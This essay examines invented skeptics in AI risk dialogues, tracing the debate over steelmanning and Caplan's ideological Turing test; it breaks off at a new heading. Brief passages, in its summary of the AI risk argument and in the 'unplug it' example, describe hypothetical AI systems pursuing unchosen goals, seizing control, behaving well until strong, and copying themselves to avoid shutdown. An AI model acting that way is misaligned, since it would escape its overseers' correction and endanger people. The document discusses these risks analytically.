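# Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test as standards for invented skeptics in AI risk dialogues

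## Invented skeptics in writing about AI risk

An invented skeptic is a character who questions whether advanced AI is dangerous, in a text whose author believes it is. Such characters appear mostly in dialogues, where one speaker holds roughly the author's view and another raises objections. Philosophers used this form long before AI, including Plato and, in the eighteenth century, David Hume.

Many of these dialogues about AI appear on LessWrong, a forum and group blog that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. The rationale on LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* page is that a fictional conversation can be a good way to illustrate a concept, and that its subject is still real. The page lists about sixty pieces, many of them on logic, ethics or no particular subject. Those on AI include Zack M. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), Rauno Arike's *A Dialogue on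 Deceptive Alignment Risks* (2024) and a 2025 piece by Steven Byrnes with "self-dialogue" in its title. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, wrote more than a quarter of the listed pieces.

These dialogues defend roughly the following argument. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people at planning, programming, persuasion and research. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it line by line. Many different underlying goals can produce behaviour that scores well in training, so the system may end up pursuing one that nobody chose. It may understand exactly what its makers wanted and still not want to do it, as a writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out. Almost any goal is easier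 to reach for a system that stays switched on, controls more resources and has fewer people in its way. A system that outclassed people could therefore take control from them, or kill them, in pursuit of some other goal.

A skeptic of AI risk doubts that advanced AI is near, that its goals will go wrong, or that people would lose control of it. Someone can hold one of these doubts without the others. If advanced AI is far off, the danger comes later but is not necessarily smaller.

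Doubts also become outdated. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A reader of an older dialogue should probably compare its skeptic's arguments with those a well-informed doubter could have made that year.

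Three of Yudkowsky's dialogues show how much the form can vary. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), which he largely wrote in 2014, a stranger in a park questions his right to expect exceptional results from himself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues with several forecasters, including Open Philanthropy, over whether facts about brains and evolution can be used to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, will arrive. In *On Fleshling Safety* (2025), two machines dispute whether the soft-bodied creatures of a distant planet could ever threaten them.

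The opponents in these pieces are skeptics because each resists some part of the author's case, though none simply declares that AI is safe. The stranger in the park doubts the author, Open Philanthropy doubts the early date, and the complacent machine of 2025 doubts an allegorical danger that represents AI.

### One author on both sides

Unlike a loss in a live debate, a fictional character's loss is hardly any evidence against the character's view, because the same author wrote both sides.

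We can see why with some made-up numbers. Suppose that capable skeptics lose live debates 80 times in 100 when their objection is bad and 40 times in 100 when it is good. A spectator who learns only that the skeptic lost should double the odds that the objection was bad, which turns even odds into two to one. Now suppose that believers who write dialogues have the skeptic lose 98 times in 100 when the objection is bad, and 95 times in 100 when it is good, because they have not noticed how good it is. The odds now rise by a factor of only 98/95, or about 1.03, which turns even odds into about 51 to 49, so the reader learns almost nothing from the outcome.

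The soundness of a refutation doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a patient reader can check the steps. But a refutation in an invented dialogue answers the objection only as the author worded it, and the exchange ends where the author chose to end it, whereas a real opponent could reply. A reader cannot tell from the skeptic's defeat alone whether the objection failed or the author put it badly.

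Even an honest writer can invent a weak skeptic. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky has his younger self explain why authors struggle to write geniuses. He borrows the reasoning from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer: if you know exactly where an excellent chess player would move, you must play at least that well yourself, because you could make that move. Similarly, an author can give a skeptic only the objections that the author knows, which may not include the strongest one. He will think he can answer most of the objections he does know, since an unanswerable one would presumably have changed his mind.

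In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky openly left an opponent's reply unwritten. His character asks Open Philanthropy how its model fits the past, and a placeholder stands in for the answer: "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here." His character then says that the missing argument has not convinced him and sketches at some length the answer he would probably give. The placeholder is candid and surely also a joke, but it gives Yudkowsky's side several paragraphs and omits the other side's reply at a point where the foundation may have had its strongest evidence.

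Readers also distort the contest because they know which side the author is on. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger who had posed as a liberal blamed part of his poor showing on an audience that knew his real politics and was warier as a result. People who open a dialogue by a famous pessimist also know the author's views, and some of them may underrate a well-written skeptic.

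The usual complaint against an invented skeptic is that the character is a straw man, a distorted and weaker version of what an opponent said, which the author attacks in its place. Suppose a real skeptic says that present AI systems show little sign of wanting anything, and a character in a dialogue says that machines can never be dangerous. The character's claim is far easier to refute, and refuting it leaves the real skeptic's claim unanswered. Shortening an objection is harmless if the missing detail would not have affected the reply. A straw man can be unintentional, since people misremember their opponents' views in convenient ways without trying. To show that a character is a straw man, a critic has to produce what the real people said and point to the difference.

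In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that his skeptic's argument is a straw man. A doubter named Humbali suggests that perhaps a computer can be generally intelligent only by simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter. A character called "Modern person" objects that this looks like an obvious straw argument and asks whether anybody would really make it. Two other characters, one of them Yudkowsky's stand-in, answer together, "YES THEY WOULD." They may well be right, but Yudkowsky wrote all four characters, so their agreement is not evidence that real people argue this way. One quotation from a real person who had made the argument would have settled the matter.

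### Portraits, composites and foils

Whether a character distorts anyone depends on whom the character stands for.

A portrait is an invented speaker who represents a named person or organisation. One example is the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 2021 dialogue, who argues that computers will match the brain's ten trillion operations per second by about 2010 and strong AI should arrive around then. Yudkowsky's character replies that Moravec has worked hard on the wrong facts, because nobody knows how much computing power AI needs at a given level of knowledge.

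An author who models a character on a real person wants to answer a position that somebody demonstrably holds. Critics cannot dismiss the reply by saying that no one believes such things, and readers can check the source. Moravec, for example, set out his forecast in the book *Mind Children* (1988). The author may also want the person's answers to follow-up questions, which the book cannot supply, so the author has to guess at them and attribute the guesses to a real person. Yudkowsky marks some of this guesswork. He calls one speaker "Imaginary Moravec" and another "Actual Ray Kurzweil", and he notes that a third is "still being paraphrased". But speeches under the plain name "Moravec" also include invention, and at one point that speaker remarks that the two men would have agreed if they had actually had the conversation.

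A composite skeptic represents a group or a common attitude rather than a named person. One example is Pat Modesto in *Hero Licensing*, who asks what the average story with a rational character achieves for its readers. Yudkowsky's character answers that he is not trying to write an average story.

An author writing about AI risk usually invents a skeptic to represent an attitude he has met in many scattered conversations, from people he doesn't want to embarrass by name. The invented skeptic can argue steadily for the whole attitude, where each real person argued for only part of it. Yudkowsky's Humbali, for example, is introduced as Pat's cousin and the "standard-bearer for good calibration, intellectual humility" and related virtues. But no real person can object that he never said what the skeptic says, and readers have no book to check it against. A composite can also combine the weak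 points of a dozen people, each of whom had only one. The author may also not feel the skeptic's doubts himself. In an aside, Yudkowsky has his older self admit that Pat's questions never crossed his mind at the time, and that he asks them now only because he is writing Pat.

A foil is an invented speaker who makes a mistake so that someone can correct it. The clearest example is in Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024), where a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated argues that because every past investor got back 144% after two years, the next ones will too. An Epistemologist replies that no one can get from past observations to a prediction without some theory.

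A foil should make one error easy to see. Yudkowsky exaggerates the Ponzi Pyramid spokesperson to teach the lesson, and readers don't need to believe that a real spokesperson talks like this. Yudkowsky also includes a Scientist, who suspects that there is something in the spokesperson's words and asks better questions about them, so readers with the same suspicion have a character to follow. The foil can mislead readers who carry it over to real disputes. The lesson has an obvious application to AI systems that have behaved well so far, but a person who is reassured by that record may also have studied how developers train the systems, and the spokesperson offers no reasons of that kind.

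A character's role can change within a dialogue. Humbali begins as the voice of a whole intellectual style but spends much of the dialogue as a foil, making errors when the argument needs them, while Moravec gets the better lines. A critic who calls Humbali unfair first needs to specify which role the character plays in the passage in question.

Authors have a selfish reason to let the other side speak well. In his post *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky cites the novelist Orson Scott Card, who held that propaganda works only if readers feel the writer has been "absolutely fair" to the opposing side. The scene that Yudkowsky counts as his own most successful moral conflict split his readers almost evenly, both on who was right and on whose side he was taking. A commenter offered *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Birth of a Nation* as counterexamples to Card's rule, since both are thoroughly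 one-sided. That seems a fair objection to the rule as a claim about propaganda. A bigger problem for AI dialogues is that the rule is about what readers feel, and readers who have never met a capable skeptic may feel that a feeble one got a fair hearing.

Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* sets Philo, a religious skeptic, against Cleanthes, who argues from the order of nature to a designer. According to the editor's note to *Letters to Gilbert Elliot (extracts)* (2012), Hume asked Elliot, a friend who differed with him on religion, to help him strengthen Cleanthes' argument. Hume himself seems to have sympathized mostly with Philo, and scholars still dispute why he then made Cleanthes the hero, a kind of puzzle that few lopsided dialogues leave. *Hume's Social Epistemology and the Dialogue Form* takes up this question.

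An author can avoid inventing a skeptic by letting a real opponent write the other side. In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI in writing on Discord, with Nate Soares as moderator. MIRI published the transcripts after fixing little more than typos and confusing sentences, so Ngo's side is what he chose to say. An author who prefers to write both parts needs another check on the skeptic, such as steelmanning or the ideological Turing test. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of the objection that anyone can build, whether or not a real skeptic has ever stated it. To pass the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a 2011 Econlib post, the author must state the skeptic's view so well that real skeptics would take the author for one of their own.

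## Steelmanning: what it asks for and who disputes it

The advice to strengthen an opponent's argument before answering it is much older than the word "steelmanning". Hume followed it when he asked Elliot to help strengthen Cleanthes' argument. The version that reached writers on AI risk comes from Steven Kaas of the blog Black Belt Bayesian. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, dates it to 2008. Kaas wrote that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, but people who want to produce truth will first fix each argument and then have to fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse."

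The joke's point is that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so someone who refutes only that argument may go on believing something false.

In March 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, gave related advice in a LessWrong post, "The Least Convenient Possible World". When a hypothetical case challenges someone's view, he wrote, they should assume that every detail goes against them and answer that version, rather than use a convenient detail to avoid the problem. For instance, a man who opposes the death penalty because courts sometimes execute the innocent should ask what he would say if courts never did. Alexander was warning people about their own evasions, while Kaas was telling them how to treat somebody else's argument, but both wanted people to face the hardest case available.

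### Who used the word first

Neither of them used the word. It appears on LessWrong in October 2011, in a footnote by Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI. The essayist Paul Graham had ranked ways of disagreeing from 0 (name-calling) to 6 (refuting the other person's central point). Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011) turned Kaas's advice into a level 7, which is to improve the argument and then refute its central point. His example was the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who repaired Richard Dawkins's main argument against the existence of God and then showed that the repaired version also failed. Wielenberg is an atheist too, so people can also steelman their allies.

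Muehlhauser writes in a footnote that people "sometimes" use the term "steel man" for the improved form of an argument, which seems to report existing usage rather than coin the term. In a later blog post, "Knocking Down a Steel Man" (7 December 2012), Chana Messinger described steelmanning as "the art of addressing the best form of the other person's argument", even if the other person never presented that form. Later writers tend to quote her wording.

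Edward Clint's *Against Steelmanning* (Skeptic Ink, 2018) dates the term's first appearance to late 2012 and credits an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Muehlhauser's footnote is a year older, unless he added it later, a possibility raised in *Updated Hierarchy of Disagreement* (2020) after a look into the history. The earliest use in Word Spy's *steel man*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, is a 2003 forum joke about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon "morph into a steel man". The joke mocks the straw man's size, which is a different idea. According to Ada Home's *History of Ada*, the US Defense Department published its requirements for the programming language Ada in June 1978 under the title Steelman, after drafts titled Strawman, Woodenman, Tinman and Ironman. It is unclear whether anyone on LessWrong remembered those drafts. Messinger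 popularized the term and Muehlhauser has the earliest known use in the modern sense, but the first person to use it was probably someone whose comment was not preserved.

### Three things people do under one name

The definition has also changed. Muehlhauser's steel man only had to be harder to defeat than the original argument. The LessWrong wiki began by copying his footnote and later switched to "constructing the strongest possible version" of a view. The later definition is harder to use as a standard, because a critic can compare a steel man with the original argument but would need to know every other possible version to check that it is the strongest.

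People who say they are steelmanning may be doing any of three things. For example, a skeptic might say of advanced AI, "We can just unplug it."

- An author can keep the claim and improve the argument for it. The skeptic might add that every AI system runs on chips in buildings, that it can do nothing without electricity, and that people control the supply.
- An author can swap the claim for a nearby one that is more plausible: faulty systems show themselves while they are weak, people shut them down, and their makers learn from each failure.
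- An author can look for any good reason on the skeptic's side. Plugs may then drop out altogether, and the skeptic may argue that training could produce systems with no goals of their own to defend.

A reader commenting on Econlib's *Strawmen, steelmen, and bad faith* in 2021 drew part of this distinction, separating steelmanning an argument, which means reading each step as generously as the speaker's own words allow, from steelmanning a position, which means finding the best case for it from any source. The confusion also shows up in the replies to JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023). Addison imagines a friend who sees that he is sad and tells him to get a dog. She talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't move him, but she also mentions that a dog lying next to her makes the house feel less empty. He keeps that premise but drops her conclusion, deciding that he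 should get a cat. One reader objected that this was almost the opposite of steelmanning as he knew it, which meant finding the assumptions that would make the friend's own conclusion valid.

The man who wanted to unplug the machine might accept the claim about catching faults early as his own. Perhaps he had something like it in mind and put it in five words because he was talking to a friend. But his claim is about a single machine, however powerful, while the replacement is about a series of machines and works only if they go wrong before they become powerful. Accepting the replacement therefore means conceding that people might be unable to unplug a powerful system, which he denied. It also requires that the faults be visible and that the makers learn the right lesson from them, and he never committed himself to either.

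The two claims also need different answers. To the claim about the plug, a believer in AI risk can reply that the system may have copied itself elsewhere, or that a business may depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to unplug it. To the claim about early faults, he can reply that a system that understands its situation may behave well until it is strong, or that its makers may train away the visible symptom and leave the cause. An author who answers only one claim leaves the other unanswered, and the claim about early faults is the better objection. A dialogue has room for both if readers can see the skeptic give up the first claim and move to the second.

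### Charity and Rapoport's rules

Many people treat steelmanning as another name for the principle of charity, which philosophers have discussed since the late 1950s. Neil Wilson, who named the principle, used it to work out whom a speaker means by a name. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the person who makes the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true and Boadicea's husband only one, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

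Charity, in this narrow sense, helps us find out what Charles means but doesn't correct his mistake. A steelmanner would drop Boadicea from his argument and answer the improved version. Clint makes much the same distinction. Charity applies only when someone's words have several plausible readings and the listener has to choose among them, whereas a steelmanner changes the argument whether or not it was ambiguous.

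The distinction is less clear when people exaggerate. A commenter on *Updated Hierarchy of Disagreement* imagines a mother whose son died in a crash without a seat belt, and who now says it is never safe to sit in a car without one. If a listener pointed out that a parked car is safe and offered her a better argument for seat belts, she would probably feel insulted. If he instead asked whether she meant that the excuse "it's only a short trip" is too dangerous to ever trust, she would probably say yes. The commenter believed that "steel man" originally meant this second response. Kaas's talk of corpses suggests otherwise, as the post's author pointed out, though he agreed that plenty of people use the word that way.

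The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized a stricter procedure, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the other person thanks the critic and wishes he had put it that way himself. The critic should then list the points on which they agree, mention anything he has learned, and only then criticize. Big Think's *Daniel Dennett's 4 rules for a good debate* presents these rules alongside steelmanning. The two are similar in spirit, but Dennett's first rule lets the other person decide whether the restatement is good enough, while a steelmanner decides for himself. Nobody can follow that rule in full with an invented skeptic, because the author also writes the skeptic's replies.

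### The dispute

People objected to the practice almost as soon as Muehlhauser described it. In a comment on *Better Disagreement*, a reader imagined a commander who sends out Goliath, only for the enemy commander to call Goliath's sword a little wimpy and offer him a bazooka. Goliath's commander has no reason to trust the weapon and resents the slight to his blacksmiths. The reader concluded that people should improve an opponent's argument privately, at least at first, and answer aloud only what the opponent said. Another reader saw a drawback: the loser may later think of the improved argument himself, notice that the rebuttal doesn't address it, and return to his old opinion. Readers of a dialogue can likewise improve a skeptic's argument and notice that the rebuttal misses it, which gives an author a good reason to improve the argument in public.

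Ozy Brennan's "Against Steelmanning" (2016) raised a more serious problem, using a Marxist and a liberal as the example. In Brendan Mooney's summary, a comment on Addison's post, people who put another person's argument in the form that seems strongest to them can miss what that person is saying, including the most important insights. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* gives a more fanciful example, in which a time-travelling ancient Roman reads an article in favour of higher unemployment benefits. He thinks it is foolish, remembers that he ought to steelman it, and decides that the benefits would display America's power and please Annona, the goddess of the grain supply. He now thinks better of the policy but has learned nothing about why anyone supports it.

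Davis accepts that this can happen. He writes that some people who believe they are improving an argument are making it worse, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first. In a later reply to a reader, he added that anyone who expects to do very badly on that test should say "I don't get it" and not steelman at all. This advice helps people who suspect that they don't understand an argument, but the Roman doesn't suspect this, because the argument finally makes sense to him.

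Yudkowsky, who wrote many of the dialogues discussed here, commented on Brennan's post. Rob Bensinger's (2022) *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* reproduces the comment. Yudkowsky wrote that the tool for understanding and communication is the ideological Turing test, not steelmanning. He would keep steelmanning for cases where somebody has met an idea only in a garbled form, such as quantum mechanics as told by the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra, and wants to know what a smart person might think. He also allowed a couple of uses in respectful conversation. A speaker can offer a steelman to show his own assumptions, or he can say that he rejects the other person's reason but accepts the conclusion on different grounds, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say no, because a point they want to make later depends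 on the exact argument.

He was blunter in 2017, in a private Facebook thread that Bensinger also quotes, where he wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". Weakmanning is attacking a real but poor argument from the other side as if it were their best. He argued that if your opponents have a good argument, the one you improvise for them is likely to be worse, and if they don't, it is false to pretend that they do. He added that if you want to look for better arguments yourself, you should do so without involving them.

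Davis calls this last piece of advice bizarre. He points out that when a colleague suggests a change to a program, programmers often accept it with changes of their own, and nobody takes offence. Each knows things the other doesn't, so the code improves as it goes back and forth. He sees no reason why arguments should be different. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's general rule, but it depends on having a second person in the exchange, and the author of an invented skeptic writes both sides.

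Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that he tries to avoid straw-manning, steel-manning and nitpicking. He finds it very unsatisfying to deal with steel-man versions of his own arguments, which "rarely resemble my actual views". He didn't count cases, but he knows his own views best. Addison replies that a steelman was never supposed to resemble them. Addison says people should think of it as fan fiction about an idea, and that whoever writes it should say so and make clear that they could not pass the other person's ideological Turing test. Messinger liked the comparison because it removes the implied boast that the steelmanner can state your views better than you can. This seems to me a fair answer for a labelled steelman, but in a portrait the character has the real person's name, and most readers will take the improvements for that person's opinions.

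In Skeptic Ink, Clint objects that steelmanning is dishonest. He argues that a straw man is wrong because it misrepresents the speaker, and that a flattering version can misrepresent the speaker too. In an example he takes from the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, members of the Westboro Baptist Church picket a synagogue with signs saying that God hates gay people. Someone calls these views ridiculous, and a friend asks whether the church isn't really suggesting that the nation's fate depends on its moral fibre. Aikin and Casey call this an iron man, which makes a bad position look respectable to people who never saw the signs. Clint also finds steelmanning condescending because it assumes that the critic already knows which arguments for a view are best.

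Yet Clint does not object to writers building the best case for a view they reject, as long as they are "not engaging with a particular opponent". He recommends this as training. His exception may cover a composite skeptic, who represents no named person, but it clearly excludes a portrait of a named person.

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pulled these objections together in 2022. He argues that what a person believes is a factual question, and that steelmanners stop treating it as one. He compares the habit to a game in which every player must get a fair share of points. Replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's next actions harder to explain. Bensinger still values steelmen for brainstorming, but calls the skill "niche". He is harder on "charity", because people use the word to mean being friendly, being accurate or improving an argument,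 often without saying which. Someone who says he is steelmanning at least announces that he is changing the argument.

Yudkowsky rejected steelmanning again in 2023, on Lex Fridman's podcast. One commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* took him to mean that he wants listeners to understand what he is saying, not to interpret him charitably. That reading fits what he wrote in 2016 and 2017.

Davis reversed Bensinger's title in January 2024. He writes that he is usually more interested in the world than in other people's models of it. He couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and he thinks that is basically fine, because he has strong reasons to doubt both and little time. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass such a test before pointing out his errors, because he would then hear about fewer of them. By contrast, he thinks people who want to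 know whether they are wrong naturally fix flawed criticisms of their views.

Davis later also objected that Kaas had recommended fixing opponents' arguments in 2008 because it serves the truth, yet by 2017 the received wisdom on LessWrong was that people should stop, on the authority of "Eliezer and Holden". The reversal is real, but the charge about authority is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky did invoke his and Karnofsky's names in the Facebook thread but then gave the reasons described above.

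Another reader of Davis's post suggested that steelmanning suits positions and the ideological Turing test suits people. This probably resolves most of the disagreement, because Davis wants to know whether a claim is true and Bensinger wants to know what somebody thinks. Someone who writes a dialogue about AI risk is both testing the claim that advanced AI is dangerous and showing readers what the people who doubt it are like.

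### What the standard asks of an invented skeptic

A steelmanner who writes a dialogue has to give the skeptic the best response to each reply as well as the best objection, since an objection that fails at the first answer was perhaps not the best one. *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman* describes a private exercise called "steelman solitaire", in which one person writes a steelman of an argument, then of the counterargument, then of the reply to that, and so on. Much the same procedure would produce a good dialogue if the writer kept going when their own side was losing.

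Steelmanning does not require an invented skeptic to resemble any real one. An author may give him an ingenious objection that no living skeptic has made and leave out the ones skeptics commonly make. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* asked why anyone would build a stronger version of an argument when he could look up the stronger versions that already exist. That is a good question for an author whose opponents have published books and papers. Inventing an objection makes sense if the published ones are poor, or if the author has read them and can see a better one.

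The weakness of steelmanning is that the author decides which version of an argument is strongest. Addison accepts this, saying that the steelmanner judges because the steelmanner is the one trying to learn. That is reasonable for someone taking private notes, but an author who believes that AI is dangerous will judge the skeptic's arguments by beliefs the skeptic doesn't share.

An honest author can go far wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people would stay in control of advanced AI if training gives systems no goals of their own, or if people catch faulty systems while they are weak. A real skeptic gives the first claim a probability of 80% and the second 30%, while the author gives them 5% and 20%. If the claims are independent, the skeptic is 86% confident that at least one is true (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), and the author is 24% confident (1 − 0.95 × 0.8).

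The author looks for the strongest objection and sincerely picks the one about early faults, which he finds four times as likely as the other. If he then refutes it completely, his own confidence falls from 24% to 5%, and he has good reason to think he has answered the other side's best argument. The skeptic's confidence falls only from 86% to 80%, because the skeptic's main reason was the other objection, which the author never addressed even though he followed the standard exactly.

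Nothing in the dialogue will alert the author if he gets the skeptics' case wrong. One reader of *Better Disagreement* recommended improving the arguments of people who aren't present, because they can't reject the result as a straw man, though he warned that they also can't clear up a misunderstanding. The author could ask some real skeptics which objection they consider strongest, and so rely on their judgement instead of his own, as the ideological Turing test requires.

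## The ideological Turing test: Caplan's proposal and the objections to it

Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on 20 June 2011 in response to another economist, Paul Krugman. Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because they listen, but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. His example of a conservative misunderstanding was the idea that liberals want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. He made a similar claim about economics, saying that Keynesians, who believe governments can soften recessions by spending, could explain the other school's case, but a fierce anti-Keynesian couldn't get the Keynesian case "remotely right".

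Caplan, a libertarian, replied on Econlib that the boast was easy to scoff at but that Krugman was "on to something", since anyone who claims to understand the other side can take a test. He also thought Krugman had the result backwards. He wrote that nobody could get a doctorate in economics from Princeton in the 1990s without learning Keynesian theory and the standard arguments about where markets fail, but that it was easy to get one without learning how a libertarian differs from a conservative.

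### How the test works

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Caplan put a human impostor in the machine's place. He proposed joining a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

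He didn't explain each feature, but it isn't hard to see what each one is for:

- The five real liberals show the judges how much real liberals vary. A liberal with unusual opinions might look like an impostor if he were alone in the room. With six people present, a judge who guesses will find the impostor one time in six.
- Random selection stops anyone from filling the room with unusually eloquent liberals, or unusually hopeless ones.
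- Everyone has a similar education, so the impostor won't stand out just because he writes like a professor.
- The chat room hides names, faces and voices.
- An hour of questions makes it hard to get by on a prepared essay, because the judges can follow up.
- The judges hold the view themselves and know how its holders talk. One reader of the post predicted that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives.

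Some readers asked why Caplan didn't just explain Keynesian economics and let people see for themselves. Another reader replied that an opponent who says you don't understand something can also say your explanation is wrong. Dennett's rule, taken from Rapoport, has the same problem, because it requires the other person to be satisfied with the restatement and a stubborn opponent can refuse forever. In Caplan's test, the judges don't know which speaker is the impostor, so they can't reject an answer merely because an opponent gave it.

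The bet would have been a poor way to settle Krugman's claim, though. The two men would have faced different judges, so nobody could have separated their skill from the judges' vigilance. If 20% of the liberal voters had picked out Caplan and 50% of the libertarian voters had picked out Krugman, Caplan would have won, but perhaps only because libertarian readers are harder to fool, or because libertarians agree with one another so much that an impostor's mistakes stand out. One reader suggested that the libertarian view is more sharply defined and so easier to predict, and in a later discussion on Econlib (2013) another wondered whether such results show only that one side is easier to mimic, or easier to fool. A third reader pointed out that Krugman had complained about conservatives, few of whom are libertarians.

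Krugman didn't take up the offer, according to *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, a post by the blogger Leah Libresco.

### What passing is supposed to show

Caplan defined passing the test as being able "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", and called this ability "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". The argument connecting the two is that someone who can state a view that well must have understood it, and people rarely understand a view they reject unless they have listened to those who hold it or read them with some patience. Listening to opponents is part of being objective, so a person who passes is probably more objective than one who fails. Caplan supported the middle of this argument with John Stuart Mill's line that a man who knows only his own side of a case knows little of that.

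The step about listening is weak because people can learn an opposing view without any special virtue. One reader, a libertarian who had once been a socialist, expected to pass easily. Another, an American Jew, was sure he could pose as a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pose as Jews, because he lived among Christians. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor who blogged at The Volokh Conspiracy, agreed with Caplan that libertarian scholars would do better than liberal ones. He gave much the same reason as the second reader, that liberal views surround libertarian scholars at work and fill the curriculum.

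Caplan expected to beat Krugman because libertarians learn the liberal worldview in their coursework, while Krugman would have to learn the libertarian one in his spare time. But if coursework explains why libertarians pass, passing is evidence of their graduate training. Krugman's failure would be slightly stronger evidence about him, since he could have chosen to study libertarianism.

Following the economist Don Boudreaux, Caplan cautioned that people should compare intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, so setting Krugman against a talk-show host would prove nothing. He also wanted both people to come from the same field. If the novelist Ayn Rand couldn't explain Keynes, that would prove no more than if Krugman couldn't explain the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Caplan also said the criterion works badly for "highly idiosyncratic views". He didn't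 say why, but if only a handful of people hold a view, there aren't enough of them to provide five real holders for the room and a separate set of judges, and a well-read opponent may never have come across it.

Caplan also drew an inference about the view itself. If people can explain a position correctly and still disagree with it, he wrote, the position is less likely to be correct. If learning to explain it leads people almost automatically to accept it, the position is more likely to be correct, and he gave free trade as an example.

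This has some merit, but it can't be right as a rule about individual dissenters. In almost any long dispute, people on both sides can explain the other view and still reject it. If each such person made the view he rejects less likely, then a view and its denial would both become less likely, which is impossible. The proportion of people who come to agree once they understand might count as evidence, but it is hard to find out. Suppose that 100 people can explain a view and 90 of them accept it. Perhaps all 100 were outsiders who studied the view and 90 changed their minds, which would be impressive. Or perhaps 90 learned it from their parents, and the other ten were outsiders who studied it and were unmoved. A survey of people who can explain the view would give the same figures in both cases.

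Some views are also quicker to learn than others. One reader pointed out that an atheist can give his whole reason in a sentence, that there is no good evidence for God, while a religious doctrine may take years to master. Many more believers can therefore explain atheism than atheists can explain theology. Caplan's rule would count this against atheism, even though the difference comes only from the length of the two cases.

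Caplan made a more modest claim on Econlib (2013) that survives these objections better. Discussing a 1972 study in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote opinion statements for both sides, he wrote that the more accurately you describe your opponents' position, the more credible your rejection of it becomes. A reader who can't follow the whole dispute has some reason to trust a critic who describes the other side accurately. But the reader needs to know that the description is accurate, and if he already knew the other side well, he would need the critic less.

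### The attempts of 2011

The first attempts were looser than Caplan's design. Within days, a post on Econlib (2011) linked to two of them: the economist Brad DeLong writing as a follower of Nozick, and Caplan writing as a conservative. One reader told Caplan, "You fooled me." Another thought his case about illegal drugs might persuade some libertarians but sounded like the work of a left-leaning moderate, and not at all like that of someone with conservative values. DeLong set out Nozick's argument in 14 steps, and a third reader replied that Nozick never made the claims in eight and a half of them. Someone else said that DeLong plainly wasn't trying to pass and was making fun of libertarians. If so, his errors tell us little about how well he could have done.

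All of these writers signed their work, as did Somin, who wrote as a liberal that same week. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he first attributed this to his signature, which put readers who knew he was a libertarian on their guard. He then reviewed his piece and found several other faults.

Somin's imitation of a liberal left out the hostility. Many liberals call free-market advocates apologists for corporations, but his imitation never did. Somin writes calmly in his own voice because he thinks aggressive rhetoric puts off everyone who doesn't already agree, and he wrote the imitation calmly too. He conceded that harsh words about opponents are one mark of a true believer, so readers are less likely to find a mild writer authentic.

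Somin had also chosen his subjects partly by how strong he thought the liberal case was. He wrote about market failure, poverty and discrimination, and he focused on absolute poverty rather than inequality because he found the liberal argument on poverty much stronger. He admitted that many liberals would disagree with him about which of their arguments are best. Like a steelmanner, he relied on his own judgment of the arguments, which probably cost him votes because liberals were the judges. Finally, the liberal he portrayed judged policies by their consequences and respected mainstream economics, which made him the kind of liberal most like Somin. A left-winger who thinks mainstream economics is vastly overrated would have been harder to portray.

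Any of these could have made him fail, and the readers' reactions don't show which one did. An anonymous repeat, which Somin said he would like to see, would at least have removed the effect of the signature.

### Understanding or mimicry

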